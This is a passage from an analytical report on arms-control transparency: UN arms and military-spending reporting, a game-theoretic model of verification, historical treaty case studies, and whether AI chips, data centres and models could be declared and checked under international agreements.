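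The next day Ryabkov told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (*Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). He added that any discussion of nuclear risks would have to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. China has consistently rejected talks on three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

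Kimball was unimpressed by the promise of a dialogue. In December he wrote for the Arms Control Association that the three countries, along with Britain and France, had held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He proposed that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers while they negotiate.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that China might accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely to have that many even if it loads every launcher. The article warns that such a limit could become unstable without formal verification. Satellites could still check this limit more easily than Kimball's ban on extra warheads.

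## Voluntary reports to the United Nations on arms and military spending

The two UN schemes kept running while Russia and Western states stopped sending one another data. In a February 2026 note to governments, UNODA (2026) counted 75 reports to the Register of Conventional Arms in 2025, out of 193 UN members. In a second note, UNODA (2026) counted 66 for the Report on Military Expenditures. Few of the governments that reported to the Register disclosed the weapons they hold.

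### What states report to the Register

The Register dates from 9 December 1991, the end of the year in which a coalition drove Iraq's army, equipped largely with imported weapons, out of Kuwait. Reports on the previous calendar year are due by 31 May, and the seven categories of major weapons are:

1. battle tanks
2. armoured combat vehicles
3. large-calibre artillery systems
4. combat aircraft, including uncrewed ones
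5. attack helicopters, including uncrewed combat aircraft with rotors
6. warships
7. missiles and missile launchers

Groups of government experts review the Register every few years and have sometimes changed the descriptions of these categories. On the advice of the 2019 group, states can also report small arms and light weapons, from revolvers to portable anti-aircraft guns, under an option called "seven plus one".

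Every transfer in the Register involves two governments, so their reports can be checked against each other. If one state reports exporting 20 tanks and the buyer reports importing 18, anyone with access to the database can see the discrepancy. A state's holdings and the weapons it builds for itself cannot be checked this way, because no second government has a record of them.

In its resolution of December 2025, the General Assembly called on all members to report their transfers and invited those "in a position to do so" to volunteer data on their holdings and national production. The table shows what governments included in the 69 reports that UNODA counted in its yearbook for 2024.

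| Content | Number of reports | Share of the 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of major weapons | 35 | 51% |
| Imports of major weapons | 32 | 46% |
| Transfers of small arms and light weapons | 56 | 81% |
| Holdings | 15 | 22% |
| Purchases from national production | 5 | 7% |
| Nil report on the seven categories | 8 | 12% |

Reporting on small arms is also optional, yet nearly four times as many states did so as reported on their holdings. Part of the reason is probably the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for the international arms trade and has its own annual reports. A state can tick a box on its treaty report to share it with UNODA, which then treats it as a submission to the Register. This saves states from reporting the same transfers twice, but the treaty report doesn't cover the weapons they already hold.

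### The dispute over holdings

If holdings were a standard part of the report, the Register would no longer expose importers more than countries that build their own weapons. It would also show more clearly whether a state is building up its forces. A state that imports 50 tanks and scraps 80 old ones ends the year with 30 fewer tanks, but its report on transfers shows only the 50 imports.

The argument against voluntary reporting is that a government would publish the size of its arsenal without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. If a state reports 200 tanks and its neighbour reports nothing, the state has given away information and received none in return. Under the Vienna Document, the neighbour has at least promised to supply its own figures.

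This difference seems to matter more than the work involved. By February 2023, 50 states had supplied their annual Vienna Document data, but only 15 states gave the UN their holdings in 2024. So at least 35 states gave other governments detailed data but gave the UN no totals. A few of them have no army, and the two figures come from different years, but most of these states must already have had the numbers.

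Secrecy towards rivals can't be the whole explanation either, because Russia and the NATO members had sent each other such data for decades. The Register's database is public, so its audience is much wider. But a national total reveals far less than a list of brigades and bases, so the security objection to reporting totals is fairly weak. The Warsaw Pact published its own totals in 1989.

Jimena Schiaffino of Argentina chaired the most recent expert group, which had 19 members. It first met in New York in December 2024, with two more sessions planned for 2025. In December 2025 the General Assembly changed the Register's scope in line with the 2025 recommendations, but kept the reporting of holdings voluntary.

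Russia's delegate called the Register a key mechanism for transparency but was sceptical of attempts to widen its scope, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate complained that the Register had served purposes it was not meant for, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes. The Security Council did this in 2006, when it used the Register's seven categories to define the heavy weapons that states could not sell to North Korea.

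This complaint is a reason to be careful about adding new categories of weapon. It is a much weaker argument against reporting holdings, since an embargo restricts sales. But expert groups of this kind normally work by consensus, so one government that distrusts any expansion can also block the reporting of holdings.

### The four forms for military spending

The early UN proposals to cut military budgets targeted states with large militaries and were meant to free money for development aid. Governments could not agree on equal cuts without first agreeing on what counted as military spending. This effort produced a detailed reporting form that is still in use, although its purpose has shifted to building confidence.

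States now choose among four forms, which are due by 30 April and cover the latest financial year for which they have data.

| Form | What the government fills in |
|---|---|
| Standardised | Spending by type of cost, with separate lines for items such as conscripts, pensions, missiles, ships and ammunition, across ten headings such as land forces, naval forces and peacekeeping |
| Simplified | Personnel, operations, procurement with construction, and research, each divided among land, naval, air and other forces |
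| Single figure | Total military spending for the year |
| Nil | A statement that the state had no military spending |

The standardised form has a column for strategic forces and a line for nuclear warheads and bombs. The single-figure form came much later, after an expert group recommended it in 2017. States may also send a form they have prepared for a regional organisation, which should help OSCE members, who already exchange budget data.

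Even a full return gives amounts of money rather than numbers of weapons. If a state reports €500 million for missiles, a reader cannot tell whether it bought 50 expensive ones or 5,000 cheap ones. Returns are more useful when compared over several years, because a sharp rise in one line suggests what the armed forces are building up.

### How many states report

UN counts of submitted reports depend on when officials made them, because governments keep sending reports after the deadline. The main source for the first counts of military spending reports is the Secretary-General's annual report, *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), which has a footnote for late submissions.

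| Year | Register | Spending, first count | Spending, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 74 | 64 | 69 |
| 2024 | 69, later 71 | 57 | 58 or 60 |
| 2025 | 75 | 62 | 66 |

Sources conflict on the number of military spending returns in 2024. The Secretary-General's report mentions three late returns, which would bring the total to 60, but UNODA's 2026 note gives 58. UNODA's yearbook also gives two totals for the Register in 2024, 65 in its introduction and 69 in its detailed account. These differences are small, but they are as large as some of the year-to-year changes, so the figures since 2023 show no clear trend for either scheme.

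The yearbook reports that participation in the Register was higher in 2022–2024 than in the previous three years, and attributes this partly to the sharing of Arms Trade Treaty reports. To that extent, the increase shows that officials found it easier to send the same information twice, and is weaker evidence that governments had become more willing to disclose information. Even with this arrangement, at least 41 of the 116 states that were party to the treaty at the end of 2024 did not appear in the Register's total for 2025.

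UNODA counts 175 governments that have reported to the Register at least once, and about 100 of them did not report in 2025. Some may have had no transfers and not bothered to file a nil report. To make filing easier, UNODA accepts a "rolling" nil report that remains valid for three years, as long as the state does not intend to import or export major weapons in that time.

The first count of spending reports rose by five between 2024 and 2025, but the returns became less detailed.

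| Form | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 23 | 23 |
| Simplified | 26 | 23 |
| Single figure | 4 | 7 |
| Nil | 4 | 8 |
| Other format | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 62 |

Returns on the two forms that break spending down fell from 49 to 46. The whole increase in total returns came from states that gave one number, reported no spending or used their own format. The total therefore makes the scheme look slightly healthier than it was.

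### What the returns contain

Kuwait filed one of the eight nil reports for 2025. It has an army, a navy and an air force, but in its entry, dated 17 March, the government told the UN that it "possesses neither armed nor military forces" and spent nothing on them in 2024. Liberia, which has a small army, submitted the same statement.

This was probably a clerical mistake. The entries from Andorra, Iceland, Kiribati and Liechtenstein, which have no armies, use exactly the same sentence, so it seems to be the nil form's standard text. A Kuwaiti official may have meant only that the ministry had nothing to send. But the UN published the entry, and a researcher who counted reports without reading them would record Kuwait as transparent.

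The summary table lists Kazakhstan as having used the detailed standardised form, but the country's entry contains only a single total of about 572 billion tenge.

Mexico used the simplified form and reported 190.75 billion pesos for its land and air forces. It left the naval column empty, so the total understates its military spending. The navy has its own ministry, so the officials who filled in the form may not have had its figures.

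Some returns on the standardised form are also less informative than they look. Australia reported A$14.1 billion of procurement but put all of it under "other", leaving the lines for aircraft, ships, missiles and armoured vehicles blank. Readers can see how much each service spent on equipment, but not what kind it bought.

Albania left the line for air force construction blank, but the air force's total only adds up if it spent about 2.8 billion lek on construction, or 8 percent of the country's military spending. A reader can work this out because the standardised form has many subtotals, but could not detect the same mistake on the single-figure form.

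Latvia was much more open. It reported spending €205 million on missiles for its air forces in 2024, over 40 percent of its procurement spending. It borders Russia and has as much reason as most states to worry about what a rival might learn, but it may also want Russia to know that it is buying missiles. Israel, which was at war during the year, reported only a total, about 173 billion shekels.

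The more careful governments explained the limits of their figures. Japan noted that it had supplied budgeted amounts instead of actual spending, and that the table excluded another 213 billion yen connected with moving American forces. Ireland warned that its figures were not final.

States' totals are also hard to compare because states count different things. Military pensions made up 39 percent of Argentina's reported spending but only 1.5 percent of Latvia's. On the standardised form, a reader can subtract the pensions and compare the rest. This isn't possible with the simplified form, which has only one line for all personnel costs, or the single-figure form, which gives only a total.

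### Which states report

Participation varies greatly by region. The figures below are UNODA's for 2024.

| Region | Reports to the Register | Spending reports |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 15 | 17 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 9 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 21 |

None of Africa's 54 UN members reported its military spending in 2024. The only African entry in the July 2025 list was Liberia's mistaken nil report.

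States that exchange military data in Europe are much more likely to report to the UN as well. The 2025 spending list included 38 of the 56 UN members that belong to the OSCE (68 percent) and 24 of the other 137 (18 percent).

This comparison can't prove that the European exchanges caused the difference, because OSCE members are also richer on average and have larger ministries. But it is consistent with the idea that a second report is easy for a government that already collects the figures for its neighbours. Democracy seems to predict reporting less reliably, since Belarus submitted the standardised form while Canada, Norway and Poland were not on the list.

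Most of the largest military powers were missing from the July 2025 list, including the United States, Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom. Governments sent four more reports later in the year, so at least one of these five, and probably more, is missing from the final total. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only France and Israel were on the July list.

The governments that did not report account for most of the world's military spending. According to UNODA's yearbook, the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India made up 60 percent of the 2024 total. Of the five, only Germany reported, and its €70 billion was roughly 3 percent of the world total. The 62 listed governments, nearly a third of UN members, therefore accounted for at most about 43 percent.

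Newer figures support this. AFP's *Global military spending surges on insecurity* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia together spent $1.48 trillion on their militaries in 2025, just over half of the world total.

The Register does much better by this measure because, according to UNODA, the largest arms exporters report to it fairly consistently. The five largest in 2020–2024 were the United States, France, Russia, China and Germany, three of which were not on the list of spending reports. The big powers evidently do not object to every kind of UN report. An exporter has less to hide, since the buyer already knows what it bought, and a government may not mind other customers finding out.

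### Why so many governments do not report

Administrative burden is a common explanation for why governments do not report, and UNODA itself writes of "reporting fatigue". The burden is probably a real problem for small ministries, which may receive several such requests a year. Sharing Arms Trade Treaty reports with the Register seems to have helped it, as one would expect if paperwork had kept some governments from reporting.

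The burden of reporting explains the missing spending reports less well. A government can use the single-figure form if it knows its own defence budget, but only seven did so in 2025. In 2022 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a guide with worked examples of returns for most UN members, based on public budgets. Officials in those countries had a model to copy, yet the first counts of reports over the next three years were 64, 57 and 62. UN staff sent reminders in March and April 2025 and held an online workshop attended by more than 40 representatives of governments and regional organisations.

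Other UN reporting schemes attract more responses. Governments sent 100 national reports in 2024 under a UN programme against the illegal trade in small arms. They report to it every two years rather than annually, which halves the work, and the subject is less sensitive because much of it concerns illegal weapons. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submitted a record 113 confidence-building reports in 2024, up from 17 in 1987, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). So fatigue with UN forms can't be the main reason for low participation in every scheme.

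Secrecy better explains the lack of data on holdings and national production. It may also explain why China and Russia do not submit detailed spending returns. But the United States, India and the United Kingdom already publish their defence budgets, so they would reveal little by copying the totals onto a UN form. Singapore also publishes its defence budget, but it was not on the July spending list. Its delegate told the UN in October 2025 that the country had reported regularly to the Register since 1993.

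The UN return may seem unnecessary to governments like these. SIPRI maintains a free database of military spending around the world, adding new figures every year and revising old ones to keep them consistent over time. A researcher who wants to compare two countries will usually find this database easier to use than UN returns that differ in currency, form and rules about pensions.

Official returns still have some value alongside the outside estimates. Jade Guiberteau Ricard, a SIPRI researcher, warned in comments published by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that new NATO spending targets could blur the line between military and other security-related expenditure. That would make national budgets harder for outsiders to interpret, and returns on a common form could help them, though the government filling in the form would gain very little.

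A government also loses nothing by not reporting. Of the 62 governments on the 2025 spending list, 15 had missed the deadline, apparently without any consequence. A state that is late with its Vienna Document data must explain the delay to the other participants. The UN resolution on spending only encourages members to tell the Secretary-General why they do not report, and a government can ignore that as easily as the request to report.

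Joining a treaty does not reliably make states report. In 2024, the 127 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and booby traps, submitted 55 annual compliance reports. That is a reporting rate of 43 percent, compared with 30 percent of UN members for the military spending report.

States might take more trouble over their reports if other governments visibly used them. UNODA describes publication as only the first step in building confidence, and suggests that officials from neighbouring countries could meet to discuss their spending. Neither UN scheme requires such meetings, so a defence ministry may receive no questions about its report after submitting it. The Secretary-General's disarmament advisers are spending 2026 and 2027 on the wider subject of confidence-building and transparency, according to the United Nations' *Work of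 the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

Publishing everything also removes one of the main incentives to take part. When Russia stopped sending New START data in 2023, it lost access to new American data. A government that sends nothing to the UN can still read other states' reports online. Restricting the databases to states that report would create some pressure to take part, but it would also shut out researchers and the public, and SIPRI's estimates would still be free to anyone.

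## Which conditions made declaration work

The United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their nuclear forces for most of the three decades after 1990, while few governments tell the UN what weapons they hold. The need for secrecy alone can't explain the difference, because Moscow and Washington had more to hide than most governments. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of the trade-off between transparency and security to work out when a state will reveal military information to a rival.

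### A game between two states

In the model, one state may build new weapons and a second state wants to prevent it. The two are also dividing something both want, such as territory, and the division depends partly on how each would do in a war. In each round, the second state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, accept the offer and try to arm. Monitoring can mean inspectors, overflights or a state's own reports, so declarations count as monitoring.

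Without a deal, the arming state tries to arm and keeps its rival's inspectors out because they would learn things that could help the rival in a war. It isn't keeping them out to hide its plans, since the rival already expects it to arm.

In a deal, the arming state refrains in return for a better settlement, which it loses if the rival catches it cheating. If neither state would do better by breaking it, the deal can last. When the rival relies on its own intelligence alone, Coe and Vaynman show that this is possible if

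δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds in one round with probability λ, and success leaves the cheater better off by *G* than punishment would. The left side is what the cheater risks losing. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, and the bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light. A successful attempt always comes to light because everyone then sees the new weapons, while the rival detects a failed one with probability τ. δ is slightly below one because later gains are worth less than immediate ones.

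Suppose an attempt to cheat costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 40, the reward for compliance is worth 5.3, and δ is 0.9. The expected profit from cheating is 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 2.6, and the rival then needs about a 50% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If its satellites and spies already give it a 60% chance, the two states can do without inspectors, but if they give it only 20%, the arming state has to reveal more.

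But revealing more also helps the rival in a war. At some point the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If that point comes at a 60% chance of detection, any arrangement between 50% and 60% would work, but if it comes at 40%, none would. A deal is possible only if the declaring state can safely reveal enough to reassure the rival.

If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, there would be no upper limit on how much of it a state could accept, and the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why arms control fails, since a state could remove that fear by letting its rival see everything.

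The model leaves out false alarms and the cost of inspections, but its authors think including them would rarely change the result. A more important limitation for declarations is that the model covers only agreements to stop a build-up, so it fits START better than the Vienna Document, which does not stop anyone from arming.

### The INF Treaty and Iraq

For the INF Treaty, there was a workable range between satellites alone, which would have revealed too little, and inspections at any time and place, which would have revealed too much. In the American debate, such inspections became known as the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because they would have let Soviet inspectors into the Kellogg's factory that made the cereal. The final treaty let inspectors check the first declarations, watch the destruction of missiles, confirm that sites had closed, visit at short notice, and monitor one factory on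 each side. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that a state puts its own secrets at greater risk as it gets closer to certainty about its rival.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, find no workable range in the case of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The United States learned of much of this only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, so it had good reason to think that satellites and spies could miss a revived programme.

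To be confident, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security.

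Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. By 2003 it had no such weapons but could not safely let inspectors confirm this, and senior American officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that the war would not have happened without this trade-off between transparency and security. That is hard to establish, because the United States also wanted Saddam gone and might have kept trying to remove him even if inspectors had found no banned weapons.

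### Warships between the world wars

The Iraqi case was one of three tests of the model, along with the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together these arms races accounted for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so they could rely on spies and newspapers to check compliance. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage but was sure it would notice a large one.

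The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and a factory for civilian aircraft could switch to military ones. Checking such limits would have required inspections like those the Allies had imposed on Germany after 1918. Britain refused to accept them, partly because inspectors would have found how low its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials worried that France, which relied on Britain's guarantee against Germany, would realise the guarantee was worth little.

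In their Cold War test, Coe and Vaynman compare the failed missile freeze of 1964 with SALT I, and the first round of INF talks with the second. They date SALT I to 1979, but it was signed in 1972, eight years after the freeze proposal. The shorter gap makes the comparison slightly better, because fewer other things had time to change.

The naval comparison is the most convincing of the three. Mostly the same governments discussed ships, aircraft and armies in the same period, so their general relations can't easily explain why they limited only ships. Coe and Vaynman also looked for evidence that governments chose ships because they saw them as more offensive, but found little in the conference records and British and American documents they examined.

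### Technologies with civilian uses

It also helped that nobody could mistake a battleship for a cargo ship. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect how easily states can control it. One is how hard it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely a rival has to look. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one use will probably see secrets about others.

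| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Best prospects, as with intercontinental missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology |
| Wide use | Agreement possible with restricted inspections or intelligence alone, as with warships and tanks | Worst prospects, as with cyber weapons and, since 2006, drones |

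They applied this scheme to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral.

This is weaker evidence for the theory than it sounds, because 22 of the 29 episodes are in the two middle categories, where the theory predicts only modest prospects. Both success and failure can fit that prediction. The failure to limit rockets in the 1960s, for example, counts as strong support. The category with the worst predicted prospects is a better test. Of its five episodes, only biological weapons produced an agreement, and that agreement has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same category.

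### Countable items that look different

Six conditions recur in the history of declaration. A scheme counts as having worked if rivals supplied detailed data for years and could rely on enough of it to judge one another's forces.

NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued about troop numbers for over a decade without agreement, then finished the CFE Treaty in 20 months by counting tanks and artillery. This strongly supports the idea that a scheme needs countable items, although relations had also improved greatly by 1990.

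Declaration also works better when the declared items don't resemble anything civilian. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from the same sites with the same boosters. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos, while its space rockets were larger and stood on well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change removed an obstacle to SALT I, and that better satellites mattered little. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites. Both changes were probably necessary, since the Americans needed satellite photographs and a visible difference between the missiles and the space rockets.

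The main counterexample is nuclear fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. So close inspection can make up for the difficulty of telling civilian and military items apart, if the host state can tolerate it.

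### An independent way to check

Satellites made SALT I possible without inspectors and later gave each side a way to question the other's START declarations. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that this kind of checking avoids the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because a state that can already photograph a rival's bases learns nothing extra by using the photographs to verify a treaty. An international sensor network can do the same job, as the one that detects nuclear tests does. But new technology can also help a state hide its weapons, and its rival then needs more access than before.

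The New START warhead declarations continued for almost three years after inspections stopped, which is the strongest evidence that a scheme can work without checks. But each side had nine years of inspections behind it and could still count the other's launchers by satellite. It is much more plausible that checks can lapse for a while than that Moscow and Washington would have started the exchange without any.

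### Tolerable exposure

The Soviet Union refused inspectors at home in the 1950s but accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they put none of its military secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that it did not object to inspections in principle. The INF Treaty is stronger evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union rejected broad inspections of the missiles it covered and then accepted narrower ones.

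A 1951 CIA study of a proposed census of armed forces shows how much the risk of disclosure varies by subject. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of atomic research, because the Soviets knew little about American work. But it thought the United States would gain more general knowledge about the other side, because Soviet society was closed.

Better inspection equipment can reduce exposure if it collects only what the two sides have agreed on. Vaynman adds that the host must be able to confirm this, which may require the inspecting state to reveal how its equipment works. Researchers have proposed methods to confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing their design, but equipment of this kind can't make a list of bases any safer to share.

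Low exposure isn't enough to make states report, as the small number of UN reports on national holdings shows. It is also easy to reason in a circle by calling an exposure tolerable because a state accepted it, so evidence from before the decision is better. In 1984, for example, the US Defense Department wanted a chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors unimpeded access to government facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept.

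### Reciprocity between comparable forces

Under START, the two largest nuclear powers gave each other the same kinds of data on forces of similar size. Many scholars think this parity is essential. Vaynman and Volpe concede that this may be true, since China seems unwilling to consider limits until it catches up with the United States.

States did not need armies of similar size to accept the same duty to report. Lithuania and Russia both accepted it under the Vienna Document, although Russia's army is far larger. NATO members also kept sending Russia their data under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) for years after Russia stopped sending its own.

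Equal duties therefore seem to matter more than equal forces, at least when an agreement doesn't limit forces. If it does, the weaker side may fear having to stay weaker, and the stronger side may not want to give up its lead.

### A use for the data

A limit gives a rival a reason to read the figures closely, as CFE members did with Russia's figures for the flank zone. The UN sets no limit on military spending, so rivals have less to check in the spending reports it collects.

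Russia's behaviour in 2022 also fits this condition, since it dropped the Vienna Document almost a year before New START, which limited American weapons. But Ukraine took part in the Vienna Document and not in New START, which gave Russia a second reason to treat the two agreements differently.

Most members of the Vienna Document still report, although it doesn't limit their forces. Even without limits, they can use the data to understand what a neighbour's army looks like before an exercise. A limit can even make declaration harder, as in the troop talks of the 1970s, where the figures determined how many soldiers each side would withdraw.

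### Rules on who sees the data

Many states report their holdings under the Vienna Document but not to the public UN Register. This is probably partly because Vienna Document reports have a smaller audience, though states also face more pressure to submit them.

Even a small group of recipients can leak data, and Russia made this one of its complaints about the Vienna Document in 2023. Coe and Vaynman suggest that in principle a third party could solve the problem by inspecting both sides and revealing only whether each was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how a state could stop trusting the inspectors.

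START I worked well with much looser publication rules than New START, so declaration does not require complete confidentiality. Both treaties, however, kept precise locations from the public.

| Condition | Strongest support | Strongest counter-case | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable items that look different | CFE counted tanks after talks about soldiers had failed | Nuclear fuel plants, which look the same for civilian and military use | Helpful, but close inspection can replace it |
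| Independent way to check | SALT I became possible once satellites could count silos | New START warhead figures after inspections stopped in 2020 | Probably needed to start a detailed exchange, less so to continue one |
| Tolerable exposure | INF succeeded after negotiators narrowed the inspections | UN reports on holdings, which reveal little but which few states file | Needed, but not enough |
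| Reciprocity between comparable forces | START, between two large and similar arsenals | Vienna Document, with equal duties for very unequal armies | Equal duties matter more than equal forces |
| Use for the data | New START data, which Russia sent for almost a year after dropping the Vienna Document | Vienna Document, which most members still apply without any limits | Probably needed, but a limit is only one possible use |
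| Rules on who sees the data | Many states that report under the Vienna Document withhold their holdings from the public UN Register | START I, under which the parties could publish most notifications | Helpful, especially for locations |

### Good relations as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that governments share data when relations are good and stop when relations worsen. This fits the broad history, in which the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I during détente and START I as the Cold War ended, and the exchanges collapsed as Russia's relations with the West broke down. If this explanation is right, the six conditions may partly result from good relations, since a government will worry less about what a friendly neighbour learns.

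Good relations do not appear to be the main reason declaration worked. If they were, rivals on better terms would share data on most weapons, and the evidence is clearly against this. Rivals would also rarely agree to inspections in tense periods, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Despite high tension between the two sides, the Korean armistice capped certain weapons and allowed inspections at designated ports of entry, as Vaynman and Volpe note. The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel also allowed inspections, but only in certain zones. Bitter enemies can therefore accept inspections if the inspectors see little beyond what they came to check. But in both cases the two sides wanted to stop fighting, so these agreements don't show that enemies would accept them while preparing for war.

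The INF Treaty is harder to classify. Vaynman discusses it in a chapter of *Enemies in Agreement* called "Agreement at the Height of Tension". In late 1983, just after the talks had broken off, the Pentagon asked for ways to monitor factory gates. But relations were much better by the signing in 1987, so the treaty could support either account.

The events of June 1979 are a better test of the two accounts. That month the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, but their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. The two governments were on the same terms in both negotiations, but they could agree only on missiles. Any spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The Soviet side wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. The talks stalled months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan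 ended détente.

Russia's withdrawals also support this. It stopped sending CFE data in 2007, long before its relations with the West were at their worst.

Still, the six conditions can't explain by themselves why New START failed in 2023. Missiles were as easy to count as before, satellites were no worse, and the limits still applied. But the war had changed relations, and Putin gave it as a reason to keep inspectors off Russian bases. Relations therefore affect one of the conditions directly, because states find exposure harder to tolerate when a rival might soon use what it learns.

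Vaynman (2026) offers a third explanation, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, makes agreement more likely because it makes a rival's future behaviour uncertain. States that had relied on informal understandings then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise fits the second pattern well.

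Political change seems to better explain when rivals reach an agreement, while the six conditions better explain which weapons it covers and how they verify compliance.

### Few cases and the same two powers

The evidence for the six conditions comes mainly from nine schemes: SALT II, INF, START I, New START, the Vienna Document, CFE, the Global Exchange and the two UN reports. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so nine schemes can't show how much each condition contributes.

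The conditions also tend to occur together. START had all six. The Vienna troop talks lacked at least two: an independent way to check declarations, and tolerable exposure. Nobody can say which absence did more damage, or whether fixing only one would have made the talks succeed.

Moscow and Washington were also the main parties to the most detailed exchanges. They had large arsenals, decades of practice and good satellites, so what worked for them may not work for others. India and Pakistan would be a useful comparison, and Vaynman includes them in her book.

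Vaynman wrote or co-wrote all the main studies behind the theory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

Comparisons within a single relationship are more reliable than the overall pattern because they hold more of the politics constant. The best example is the missile and anti-satellite talks of 1979, which support the view that the kind of weapon matters. The nine schemes offer no comparable test of what happens without any independent check, because those that gave rivals detailed data on each other's most important weapons also let them verify at least some of it.

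## Whether AI assets can be counted and checked

Declarations have worked best for items that rivals could count, tell apart from civilian goods and check independently. A state declaring its military AI would first have to decide what to list, and the options differ widely on these three points. In the table, FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs to train or run an AI model.

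| Asset | Unit | Do military examples look different? | How long a declaration stays accurate | Countable? | Independently checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A chip, or a standard amount of computing speed | No | Weeks | Yes | Partly, and much better for new chips than for existing ones |
| Data centres | A site, or its power supply in megawatts | Rarely | Years for the location, days for the contents | Yes | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones |
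| Training runs | FLOP | No | Days | In principle | Not yet, without access to the site |
| Models | A version or a copy | No | Seconds | No | Barely |
| Fielded military systems | A vehicle or weapon | The vehicle often does, its software does not | Until the next software update | Vehicles yes, AI functions no | Vehicles yes, AI functions barely |
| Spending | Money | Only in the accounts | A year | Yes, but states define it differently | Partly |

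### AI chips

An AI chip is a specialised processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. It is a physical object, often with a serial number, so a state can count its chips much as it counts its missiles. But chips vary greatly in speed, so a count alone is a poor measure of what a state can do with them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. To account for differences in chip speed, the treaty measures chips against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, with one H100-equivalent set at 989 trillion operations a second. A state that replaced 1,000 chips with 1,000 others three times as fast would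 report the same number of chips but three times as many H100-equivalents.

The MIRI draft borrows from START I. Within 120 days, each state would register every cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Each state would update it at least every 90 days, twice as often as under New START, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

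An army's chips look the same as a university's. Under START, the two sides could leave most civilian rockets out of their lists, but a chip register would have to include civilian chips because a government could switch them to military work very quickly. The register would therefore list millions of items instead of hundreds. Scher and colleagues also concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, which is why their threshold depends on a cluster's total computing speed.

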